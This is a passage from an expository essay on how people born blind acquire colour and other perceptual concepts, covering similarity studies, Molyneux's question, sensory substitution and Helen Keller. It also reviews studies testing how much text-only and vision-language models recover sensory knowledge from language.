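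People might produce such ratings just by remembering which words other people use together. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because similarity ratings predict performance on other tasks involving concepts. That reason is weak, since word associations could help with those tasks too. The young girl's behaviour is better evidence, because hiding something from someone's view takes more than knowing which words go together. Still, verbs of seeing and light may be an easy case. Sounds also have duration, strength and rhythm, so a blind person can understand how a flash differs from a glow by thinking of a bang and a hum. Nothing in hearing or touch corresponds as neatly to the difference between red and green.

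### The colour circle without sight

When sighted people judge how similar colour names are, their judgments usually form a circle that runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet, and back to red. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, asked three groups of 16 students to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. For each group, a program then placed the names on a flat map, with those the group had judged similar close together.

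All three groups' maps formed a circle. The only differences in order for those born blind were that gold and yellow had changed places, as had purple and violet. But individuals fitted their group's map to very different degrees:

| | Sighted | Lost sight at about 15 | Blind from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in judgments that the group's map explains | 79% | 72% | 44% |
| People for whom it explains more than half | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

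The map explained 83% of the variation in the judgments of one student born blind, but only 8% in another's. The students born blind said they had learned about colours mainly from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress for sighted people. Only five reported thinking of a rainbow or colour wheel during the task, but the circle also appeared in the judgments of those who reported using no such aid.

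Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had reached a less favourable conclusion. In an early report of their work, as Marmor describes it, the judgments of six people born blind formed only two clusters, one of warm colours and one of cool. In the published version, *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), every totally blind participant fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

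Marmor suggested that differences in age or the small number of blind participants might explain the disagreement. The two studies also emphasised different things. A group can produce a circle on average even if many members don't, and more than half of Marmor's blind participants fitted the circle poorly. The results are therefore compatible if some people born blind learn the full arrangement and others learn only parts of it. *How the Blind “See” Colour* (Saysani, 2017) was partly a response to the inconsistent findings, and again found an approximate circle in people born blind. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people matched tones to colour names. Blind and sighted people made similar choices, except that the blind participants didn't distinguish red from green.

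Colour-blind people have some colour vision but also know the usual colour names, so they provide a further test. When Shepard and Cooper gave them only the names, their judgments formed the ordinary colour circle. When they saw the colours, the circle collapsed, with reds and greens close together. Saysani found that printing the names on the coloured cards immediately separated the reds from the greens. The same person can therefore have one arrangement of colours from sight and another from language. This strengthens the worry that knowledge of colour words contributed to the agreement Kawakita and colleagues found between people's colour judgments.

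The blind students who produced a good circle had a structural match with sighted people, at least for nine colour names, without having seen any of the colours. Marmor thought they still lacked one part of the words' meaning, because if they suddenly gained sight, they could not point to the things that "red" applies to.

### Remembered facts and invented objects

A person can know that red is like orange without understanding why a strawberry is red. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) compared 20 people born blind with 19 sighted people to test whether people born blind also understand why things have the colours they do.

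The researchers first asked for the usual colours of familiar objects. According to Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, compared with nearly all the sighted ones. To measure agreement, the researchers calculated the chance that two answers picked at random would be the same:

agreement = Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)]

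Here *N* is the total number of answers, and *n* is the number of people who gave a particular colour. If ten people say yellow, five say green and five say brown, the score is (90 + 20 + 20)/380, or about 0.34. If everyone says yellow, the score is 1. The blind group's scores were clearly lower for both natural and manufactured things.

The researchers then asked how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Both groups gave high ratings to natural things, such as lemons, and to manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. They gave lower ratings to things like cars, which come in whatever colours people choose. When the researchers asked instead whether two people would use the object for the same purpose, both groups gave high ratings to cars and low ones to natural things. So the participants weren't just assuming that natural things of one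 kind are alike in every way.

The participants could still have been remembering what they had heard about lemons and stop signs. To rule this out, the researchers invented objects that no participant could have heard of. They asked participants to imagine discovering an unknown people on a remote island. The islanders had, for example, spiky green gems called Enlies, which they used for power, and triangular yellow gadgets that sprayed odourless chemicals in their homes. Participants judged whether the next gem or gadget they came across would have the same colour as the first.

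The two groups gave nearly identical patterns of answers. With real objects, the blind participants had been somewhat less sure than the sighted that natural things of the same kind share a colour. This difference disappeared with invented objects, which suggests that it came from gaps in the blind participants' knowledge of particular things rather than from a different general understanding of how colour works.

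Finally, participants explained why things have their colours. For natural things, about a third of each group said the things just have those colours, and a similar share described a process such as photosynthesis. For manufactured things with a purposeful colour, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter mentioned visibility. For other manufactured things, 64% of one group and 44% of the other attributed the colour to taste.

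These answers are hard to reconcile with Locke's marigold. Someone who thought that "colour" meant texture would expect two cars to share it, since nearly all cars are smooth. But the island task tests only whether people know which things have the same colour and why, so a person could do well without knowing whether green looks more like blue or like red. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, found that people born blind judged how many colours an object has partly from its purpose, so they may also be able to infer more than whether two things match.

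### The appearance of animals

Blind people might learn what things look like by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey". They might also work it out from what kind of thing it is, for instance by concluding that a robin has feathers because it is a bird. Kim, Elli and Bedny set these explanations against each other, using the fact that some features are easier to describe than others. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour, using cards with the animals' names in Braille or print. They then applied the agreement formula to the words that sighted people used for their groups, taking a higher score to mean that the feature was easier to put into words:

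| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily sighted people described their groups | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups' sorting | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, whereas they should have agreed most about it if they relied mainly on descriptions. Every blind participant's colour sorting differed detectably from the sighted group's.

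The blind participants' mistakes also suggest inference. Half of them thought that hippos have fur, and 30% thought that elephants do, as one might expect of mammals. When asked whether a parrot, a giraffe or an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind participants knew or guessed that sharks have scales, while most sighted people answered that they have skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily.

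Colour is harder to infer, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but belong to very different groups. People may also rarely mention an animal's colour, even though it is easy to do so. The title of a reply by Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition*, argues that such language doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the low agreement about colour is weaker evidence against learning from descriptions, since there may have been few to learn from. The errors about fur and shape would still favour inference.

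People can also know what colour something is without using that knowledge. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. A sighted person may group a lemon with a banana because both are yellow, but a blind person rarely has any use for knowing that bananas are yellow. The difference between blind and sighted people's concepts may be unusually large for animals, which few people handle. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* compared how the two groups described and mimed various things, and found that they shared much of their knowledge but differed most about animals.

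### "Rainbow" in the brain

Similar answers could come from different processes in the brain. Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people as they listened to words in Mandarin. The key comparison was between things blind people can perceive in some way, such as rain, and things they can't, such as a rainbow. The researchers similarly compared "beach" with "island" and "square" with "red". They also included abstract words, such as "freedom", and names of everyday objects, such as "cup".

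The differences appeared in the left anterior temporal lobe, a region near the front of the brain's side that contributes to knowledge of meanings. In its upper part, people born blind had more activity for "rainbow" than for "rain", but sighted people didn't. An inner part responded more to words for things that the blind participants could perceive. In both groups, though, an outer part responded more to "freedom" than to "rainbow", and the usual differences between abstract words and everyday objects were similar. The connections between these areas and the rest of the brain also did not differ greatly between the groups.

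In the Harvard Gazette (2019), Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, says that in people born blind, responses to "red" occur in the same areas as responses to "justice", but adds that the answer is still far from definitive. The published results support a more limited comparison. For a blind person, red resembles justice in that neither has any quality the person can perceive, but the outer part of the region still distinguishes abstract ideas from visible things. The researchers also measured how strongly an area responds, which can be the same for two words even if the area represents their meanings differently.

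Studies of similarity address the structure of this knowledge more directly. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, found that an upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both blind and sighted people, while some other areas did so only in the sighted. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses evidence that colour similarity affects visual areas in sighted people and language-related areas in blind people. Sighted people thus seem to have one representation of colour that resembles blind people's and another that depends on having seen colours.

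Touch provides information about shape, so one would expect a closer match between blind and sighted people for shape. *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex* reports such a match in a brain area that processes visible shape in sighted people. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that people born blind had the usual brain specialisation for living things, but judged the similarity of different birds quite differently from sighted people.

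### From touch to sight

William Molyneux, a Dublin lawyer whose wife was blind, asked Locke about a person born blind who has learned to tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person gained sight, could they tell which was which just by looking? Molyneux and Locke both thought not. The philosopher George Berkeley agreed, because he held that sight would give the person new ideas that had nothing in common with those of touch.

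Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz disagreed. He thought the person could identify the shapes, provided they knew that one was the cube and the other the sphere. A cube has eight corners and a sphere has none, whether one sees the shapes or feels them. Leibniz was in effect proposing to match the two senses by structure, much as Goldstone and Rogosky's program matches two sets of concepts. But *Investigating what felt shapes look like* explains that, on the standard reading, Molyneux's question doesn't allow the person to work out the answer. It asks whether they would recognise the shapes at once because sight and touch share a spatial structure.

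Richard Held and colleagues (2011), in *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, tested five patients aged 8 to 17 in India, soon after surgery had given them useful sight. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes their earlier eyesight as very little or none. The researchers made 20 pairs of shapes that resembled large toy building blocks. A patient saw or felt one shape, then chose it from a pair:

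| First shape | Choice between two shapes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | By touch | 98% |
| Seen | By sight | 92% |
| Felt | By sight | 58% |

Guessing would give 50%. The patients could tell the shapes apart by each sense but could hardly match them across the two. Three of them did markedly better when retested later, one after only five days, although the researchers had not trained them on the task.

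The first result seems to support Locke, but the philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not have seen the shapes as solid. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* explains that they could have matched one sight to another by a simple feature, such as the number of lines. Suppose that, from the patient's seat, one block looks like a patch with four edges and the other like a patch with six. The patient could match the pictures by counting edges, but the count wouldn't reveal which solid they had just held. The 92% therefore doesn't establish that the patients saw anything they could have matched to what they felt.

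Schwenkler proposed either letting the patients move around the objects, which would help them see three-dimensional shape, or using simpler or flat shapes. Kevin Connolly, another philosopher, accepted using simpler or flat shapes but rejected letting the patients move around, because newly sighted people may not yet understand depth cues. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* argues that even using simpler or flat shapes has problems, though researchers might overcome them.

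Long blindness also affects the visual system. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* notes that people who have cataracts removed after many years often have very poor visual acuity. No real patient sees clearly straight away, as Molyneux's imaginary person does. *Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* describes a man called SB, who lost his sight at ten months and regained it about fifty years later. He could recognise colours and simple shapes but had great difficulty with faces, depth and everyday objects. Soon after his operation, SB also read capital letters by sight, having learned them by touch at a school for the blind. But he had seen during his first months of life, and psychologists first tested him several weeks after the surgery, so his reading may not show the transfer from touch to sight that Locke thought impossible.

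Held's patients improved within days on unusual shapes, and that speed matters as much as their first scores. If seen and felt shapes had nothing in common, as Berkeley thought, the patients would have had to learn each connection separately, as people learn the names of things. Perhaps a few days of looking at things in their hands taught them a general rule instead, or perhaps their sight improved enough to reveal a structure that touch already had. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, but both require the two senses to share some structure.

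### A different sensor for the same objects

*Sensory substitution* gives a person new information through a sense that already works. In *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection*, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues (1969) connected a television camera to a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in the back of a chair. Each point vibrated when the matching part of the picture was bright. After training, blind people could recognise objects such as a telephone, a chair and a cup from the pattern on their skin alone.

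People who received a camera's image as vibrations on their backs began to describe objects in front of them once they could aim the camera themselves. When someone else moved it, they felt only a tickling. In a well-known incident, someone unexpectedly zoomed in the lens, and a user leaned back and raised his arms as if something were rushing towards him, although the vibration came from behind. Users also learned that a nearer thing can hide a farther one and that things look larger as they approach, though they don't feel larger.

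Other devices turn pictures into sound. Peter Meijer's system, The vOICe, sweeps across an image from left to right about once a second. Height determines pitch and brightness determines loudness, so a bright line that slopes upwards produces a rising tone, and two dots one above the other produce two notes at once. Some people born blind have learned to identify letters, faces and household objects this way.

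Both kinds of device use a camera as the sensor, and the skin or ears carry its signals to the brain. Users therefore get some of the information about a cup that a sighted person gets, but far less, since the chair had 400 points and the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The results are good evidence that a shape concept doesn't depend on one particular sense. It is less clear whether people can acquire new concepts this way, because the users already knew cups by touch and only had to connect a new signal with them.

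Researchers also disagree about whether the user sees. The lens incident suggests that something like vision has replaced the feeling on the skin. In *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray (2012) compare using such a device to reading. A reader learns to go straight from marks on paper to their meaning but still sees the marks, and users can likewise still attend to the vibration or the sound. Most users need long training, which fits this comparison better than the idea that they have gained a new sense.

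Colour is a harder case, because the first devices conveyed only light and dark. A later device, EyeMusic, uses a different instrument for each of several colours, such as an organ for red and brass for blue. With such a device, a blind user can pick out the things that a colour word applies to, which Marmor thought blind people had no means of doing. But the choice of instruments is arbitrary, so red need not sound more like yellow than like blue. The user would still have to learn from other people which colours are alike.

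### Helen Keller

Helen Keller is a well-known example of someone who understood a world she couldn't see or hear. Born in 1880, she lost her sight and hearing through illness at 19 months. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand, including "water" as water from a pump ran over her other hand. Keller later earned a university degree and wrote books that describe colours, landscapes and sounds.

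Helen Keller's case doesn't show that a mind can acquire concepts almost entirely from language, or what it could learn from words without any senses. She still had touch, smell and taste, and she explored the world with them constantly. Her lesson at the pump joined a word to something she could feel. She had also seen and heard for a year and a half, long enough to learn a few spoken words, and by her own account she continued to use a version of "water" after her illness. Before Sullivan arrived, she already communicated with dozens of gestures.

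Keller's writing about colour is better evidence for the narrower claim that people can use a difference within one sense to understand the form of a difference within another. In *The World I Live In* (1908), she explains that she could understand how scarlet differs from crimson because an orange doesn't smell like a grapefruit. This is more careful than the trumpet comparison because it doesn't suppose that scarlet resembles any particular smell. Readers still couldn't tell how much of a visual description came from her own understanding and how much from books. When she was 11, she published a story that closely resembled one someone had read to her years before, apparently without remembering that she had heard it.

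Laura Bridgman, whom Samuel Gridley Howe had taught at a school in Boston half a century earlier, had even less to rely on. Scarlet fever at the age of two left her without sight, hearing or smell, and with little sense of taste. She learned to read, write and converse through touch alone. But Howe began her lessons by attaching raised labels to spoons, knives and keys, so she could feel the objects her first words named.

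## How far can a machine learn perceptual concepts from text alone?

Laura Bridgman could feel a spoon as she learned the word for it, but a text-only model receives only the word. Anything it learns about how things look or smell, or how much they weigh, has to come from what people have written.

### Colours and the words around them

Most people think of red as hot and blue as cold. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) notes that many people born blind make very similar associations. If they learn these from language, the information should be in the text that other people produce. The same researchers had already looked for it there in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan, 2021), using word embeddings from a simple program that learns to predict which words occur near one another. The method relies on the tendency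 of words used in similar contexts to have similar meanings, which *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* calls the distributional hypothesis.

Simple counts show how this can work. Suppose that in a small collection of text, four words appear near "ice" and "ember" this often:

| | Near "ice" | Near "ember" |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 4 | 0 |
| hot | 0 | 4 |
| blue | 3 | 1 |
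| red | 1 | 3 |

Text can link "blue" to "cold" even if the two words never appear in the same sentence, because both appear near "ice". Subtracting the counts for "cold" from those for "hot" gives a direction from cold to hot, (−4, 4). *Cosine similarity* then measures how closely a colour word's counts point in that direction, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. Red scores 0.45, on the hot side, and blue scores −0.45, on the cold side.

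van Paridon and colleagues did this with embeddings of 300 numbers per word. They compared the results with ratings that Saysani had collected from 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people, who placed nine colours on 17 scales such as cold–hot and unripe–ripe. With embeddings trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the text measure predicted a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. A few obvious pairs, such as green and unripe, did not explain the result. When the researchers allowed for how often people name a colour in response to an adjective, the figures fell only to 0.58 and 0.37.

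Fiction predicted the ratings better than transcribed speech did, perhaps because novels contain more phrases like "green with jealousy". But in a separate group of 100 students, those who read more fiction did not give ratings closer to the fiction-based measure.

The researchers then deleted sentences from the fiction and trained new embeddings. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives made no real difference. They also asked students to name things that fit a pair of words, such as something both red and fast. At least two students gave the same answer in 242 cases, and after the researchers removed every sentence containing any of those answers, the embeddings predicted the ratings much less well. This is like deleting the sentences about ice and embers in the small example above. Some of the drop may come from having less text to learn from,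 but the result suggests that the associations depend largely on indirect links through familiar things.

Word statistics can also mislead. People rarely write that a banana is yellow, but they may mention that one is green. Hauptman and colleagues cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that some smaller language models give "green" as the colour of a banana, a mistake that blind people don't seem to make.

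Language may convey an association at less than full strength. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. It isn't clear whether blind people's judgements generally follow word statistics more closely than sighted people's. When *Embodied language of emotions* asked Italian speakers to link emotions to parts of the body, the answers of people born blind correlated more strongly with a text-based measure (0.38) than those of sighted people (0.29). For colours, however, van Paridon and colleagues found that sighted people's ratings followed word statistics more closely and varied less from person to person.

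### Early tests of language models

Language models learn from far more text than these embeddings do, and they represent a word differently depending on its context. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) that the way text-only models arranged colour terms partly matched how people perceive the colours. The match was closer for some colours than for others, partly because of how people use the words, including how often a colour term occurs in fixed combinations such as "red tape", which doesn't describe the colour of anything.

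Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a few examples could connect the structure a model learns from text to something outside it. They showed models what "left" meant in a small grid written out as text, then tested them on "right". They did the same with colours, using numerical codes. Small models mostly failed, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could apply what it had learned to some words that weren't in the examples. Similarly, one known match led to others in Goldstone and Rogosky's simulations.

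In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were. The models' answers correlated with people's for all six sets of stimuli, and reproduced the colour circle. The six "modalities" covered only three senses: hearing (pitch, loudness, consonants and the timbre of instruments), sight (colour) and taste.

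Written text also contains numerical information about colour. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) points out that web pages specify colours with codes, often close to sentences about the things shown. The code for pure red is FF0000, which sets a screen's red light to 255 and its green and blue lights to 0. A common orange is FFA500, or (255, 165, 0), and pure blue is 0000FF, or (0, 0, 255). The straight-line distance from red to orange is therefore 165, compared with 361 from red to blue. A program could calculate that red is closer to orange than to blue without receiving an image.

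Mukherjee and colleagues gave GPT-4 the codes for 71 colours and asked how strongly it associated each colour with concepts ranging from "carrot" to "justice". Its answers correlated strongly with the ratings of people who had seen the colours. GPT-4 may not have learned these associations from text alone, because the researchers describe it as multimodal. The codes also complicate the idea of "text alone", because they specify mixtures of three lights that engineers chose to suit the human eye. A model that learns from them receives something close to a camera's pixel values.

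### From emotions to movements

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, which extends beyond colour, in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 English words on 18 features and compared the answers with existing human ratings. Seven features, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, did not refer to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, including the sense of one's own internal state, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. For "flower", for example, a model had to rate how much people experience it by smelling and how much through actions of the torso.

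People differ in their ratings, so Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less well:

| Model | Training data, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
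| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The decline was less regular when Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how similar the words were to one another in the human and model ratings. For the two OpenAI models, agreement was only slightly lower on sensory features than on non-sensorimotor ones, but much lower on motor features. For the two Google models, it was much lower on both. Controlling for concreteness hardly changed the correlations, so the pattern was not just a difference between concrete and abstract words.

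Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may write less about how they move than about what they perceive, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. The first seems plausible for many everyday actions. Recipe writers, for example, tell readers to stir the sauce but seldom mention what the shoulder does. The ratings can't distinguish between the two explanations, because a model without a body also lacks the information people leave out of their writing.

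To estimate what images added, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM. They expected the models trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini, to improve most on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings. For example, ratings of how easy a thing is to imagine have a correlation of 0.69 with ratings of how visual it is, while taste ratings have a correlation of 0.01. The strength of this correlation explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between features for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair.

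The result is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images. It also came much closer to people on taste, which images are unlikely to explain. The standardised gap between its agreement with people and people's agreement with one another was 0.05, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so at least some of GPT-4's advantage probably came from better training in general.

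### Adding images to the same model

A better comparison is between a text model and the same model after further training with images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*. The 30 models they tested included several pairs in which the developers had built a vision-language model directly from a text-only one.

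The first test compared embeddings. It checked whether a model's representation of each of 349 sensory adjectives, such as "small", was closer to that of a synonym ("little") than to that of an antonym ("big"). This is hard to learn from context because antonyms often fit the same sentence, as "hot" and "cold" do in a sentence about soup. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score, 72%. Models also tended to treat words as similar because they were spelled alike, as with "sugarless" and "sugary". The vision-language models did no better than their text-only counterparts overall, although CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, had the highest score on visual words.

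The second test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, sound, touch, taste and smell. The models received no pictures, so the questions tested what they had retained from training. The table shows the percentage correct for the four pairs:

| Text-only model | Score | Same model with vision added | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3 | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0 | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6 |
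| Qwen2-7B | 49.4 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3 | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9 |

The average gain was only 2.32 percentage points. People scored 86%, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%. Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show what current ones can do.

Models did worst on the visual questions, but many of these required more than knowing what things look like. One asked which way the opening of a 7 faces after the numeral is turned 45 degrees anticlockwise. The questions about other senses mostly asked for comparisons, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. On those, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%. A model can learn from text that pineapples are rough, because many people have written about it. The low visual scores therefore seem to reflect difficulty with imagining rotation and position more than lacking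 a particular sense.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the four pairs, adding vision raised scores by an average of 2.7 points on visual questions and 1.4 points on the others, so the larger gain was where Xu and colleagues would expect it. It may have been so small because Yang and colleagues held the original text model constant, which excluded the other improvements between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the comparison. The studies also used different tasks, and a model can learn from captioned photographs that flowers are highly visual without learning to rotate a 7. Yang and colleagues blame the training data, since static pictures with captions contain little information about how things change when someone folds, turns or moves them.

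### When the question changes the answer

A model may have information about the senses and still fail to use it in a particular test. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 other words. The ratings covered the same 11 sensory and motor features that Xu and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues also trained one version on ratings of Dutch words, which covered only the six senses, and another on some of Yang and colleagues' questions.

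Training on English ratings raised the model's structural match with people on the English words, measured by RSA, from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58. The Dutch version also improved on motor features, from 0.11 to 0.35, although its training had not included them. None of the English test words appeared in the English training set, and no new sensor supplied information about them. The model must already have had much of the relevant information and learned from the ratings how to use it in this task.

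It is less clear that the training improved the model's grasp of sensory experience. The ratings summarize what people reported, so the model learned to predict those reports. Training on Yang and colleagues' questions also transferred poorly to the ratings. On five of the 11 features, the model trained this way did no better than the original. If training on one test barely improves results on the other, the same model can easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

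Even a model's initial agreement with people seems to depend on how its ratings are collected. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but its original ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 agreed with individual people on the same feature at least as well as people agreed with one another. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model, but it also rated one word at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues gave their models lists of 58 words. The lists began with five unambiguous examples and made it easier to tell what counted as high or low.

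More recent models show a similar gap between answering a direct question and using the same information unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. When asked to rate nouns for features such as colour, touch and emotion, the best model had an average correlation of 0.76 with people, where the highest achievable correlation was about 0.89. The researchers also asked the models to list the properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", and sorted the answers by type, such as sensory or social. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people would be more than 0.9. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and inner states. Larger models were better at rating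 but not reliably better at listing.

A model's unprompted writing also depends on the style its developers encouraged. *The Zero Body Problem* (Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno, 2025) compared short stories by people with stories by 19 models. Most models used less sensory language than people, but Google's Gemini models used more. The paper also found that, in a set of paired responses used to train models on human preferences, the rejected responses contained more visual language than the preferred ones. A model that writes few descriptions may therefore have learned that people prefer plainer answers, so its stories are weak evidence of what it knows about sight.

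### How many colours does a fairy-tale book have?

People born blind are the usual example of how much language can teach about a missing sense. Researchers often compare text-only models with them but seldom give both the same task. Hauptman and colleagues did, asking 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have.

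The objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, many colours helped one object serve its purpose but were irrelevant or distracting in the other. One pair was a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit candies and mild painkillers. The blind participants couldn't have counted the colours, and few people ever mention how many colours a manual has. But the participants could reason that a publisher wants to attract children to the fairy-tale book and doesn't want to distract readers from the manual's instructions.

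The researchers set aside 40 of the sighted people as a reference group. In the table, the first column of figures gives the average correlation between each person's estimates and those of the reference group or GPT-4. The second compares group averages for the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours the fairy-tale book had than the manual:

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within the 30 pairs |
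|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with the sighted reference group | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects whose function would benefit from them, and the size of this effect did not differ detectably between the three. A separate group had rated how much having many colours would help each object's function. These ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the blind group's estimates and 0.84 with the sighted group's. In their explanations, sighted people often mentioned books they owned, while blind people referred to what the maker wanted, with one saying that colours "grab a kid's attention".

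The differences within pairs are the more demanding test, because the objects in a pair have the same shape and must be told apart by something else. GPT-4's differences followed the blind group's but not reliably the sighted group's. For scrapbooking tape, sighted people estimated somewhat fewer colours than for the average object and blind people somewhat more, while GPT-4's estimate was nearly five standard deviations above its own average. Perhaps the tape's purpose suggests many colours to anyone who hasn't seen a typical roll.

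GPT-4 seems to think about colour only partly as a blind person does. The blind group's differences agreed with those of both GPT-4 and sighted people, whereas GPT-4's agreed only with the blind group's. Hauptman and colleagues take this to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. GPT-4's lower figures across all 60 objects are less informative, because the reference group's estimates were averaged over 40 people, which removes much of the random variation that a single model's answers may contain.

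Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained exclusively on text, while Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images. If Xu and colleagues are right, the experiment isn't a pure test of learning from text. But training on images should have made GPT-4 more like sighted people, so it wouldn't easily explain why GPT-4 differed from them in ways that resembled the blind group's differences.

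### Where the comparison with blind people breaks down

A person born blind has handled objects such as books, painkillers and sweets, so language has to supply their colours but not their shape, weight or use. A text-only model has to learn all of these from text. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) makes a similar point about children. Blind children generally learn words and grammar on much the same schedule as sighted children, with specific difficulties only where no other sense can stand in for sight. Their success shows that children can learn language without vision, but not that they could learn it without any senses.

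Besides providing sensory information, a body lets a learner test what it knows by acting. The blind three-year-old who blocked her mother's view of an object was acting on what she knew about seeing, and her mother's response could show whether she was right. During training on existing text, a model predicts the next word but can't move anything to test what it has learned. This may partly explain why movement was the weakest area in Xu and colleagues' study.

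A language model can be trained on far more text than a person could read, so it can learn facts that most people never come across. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. According to Hauptman and colleagues, GPT-4 describes aardvarks as brown and axolotls as pink. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* cites evidence that the language blind children hear isn't systematically different from what sighted children hear, so they don't seem to receive special descriptions to make up for their lack of sight.

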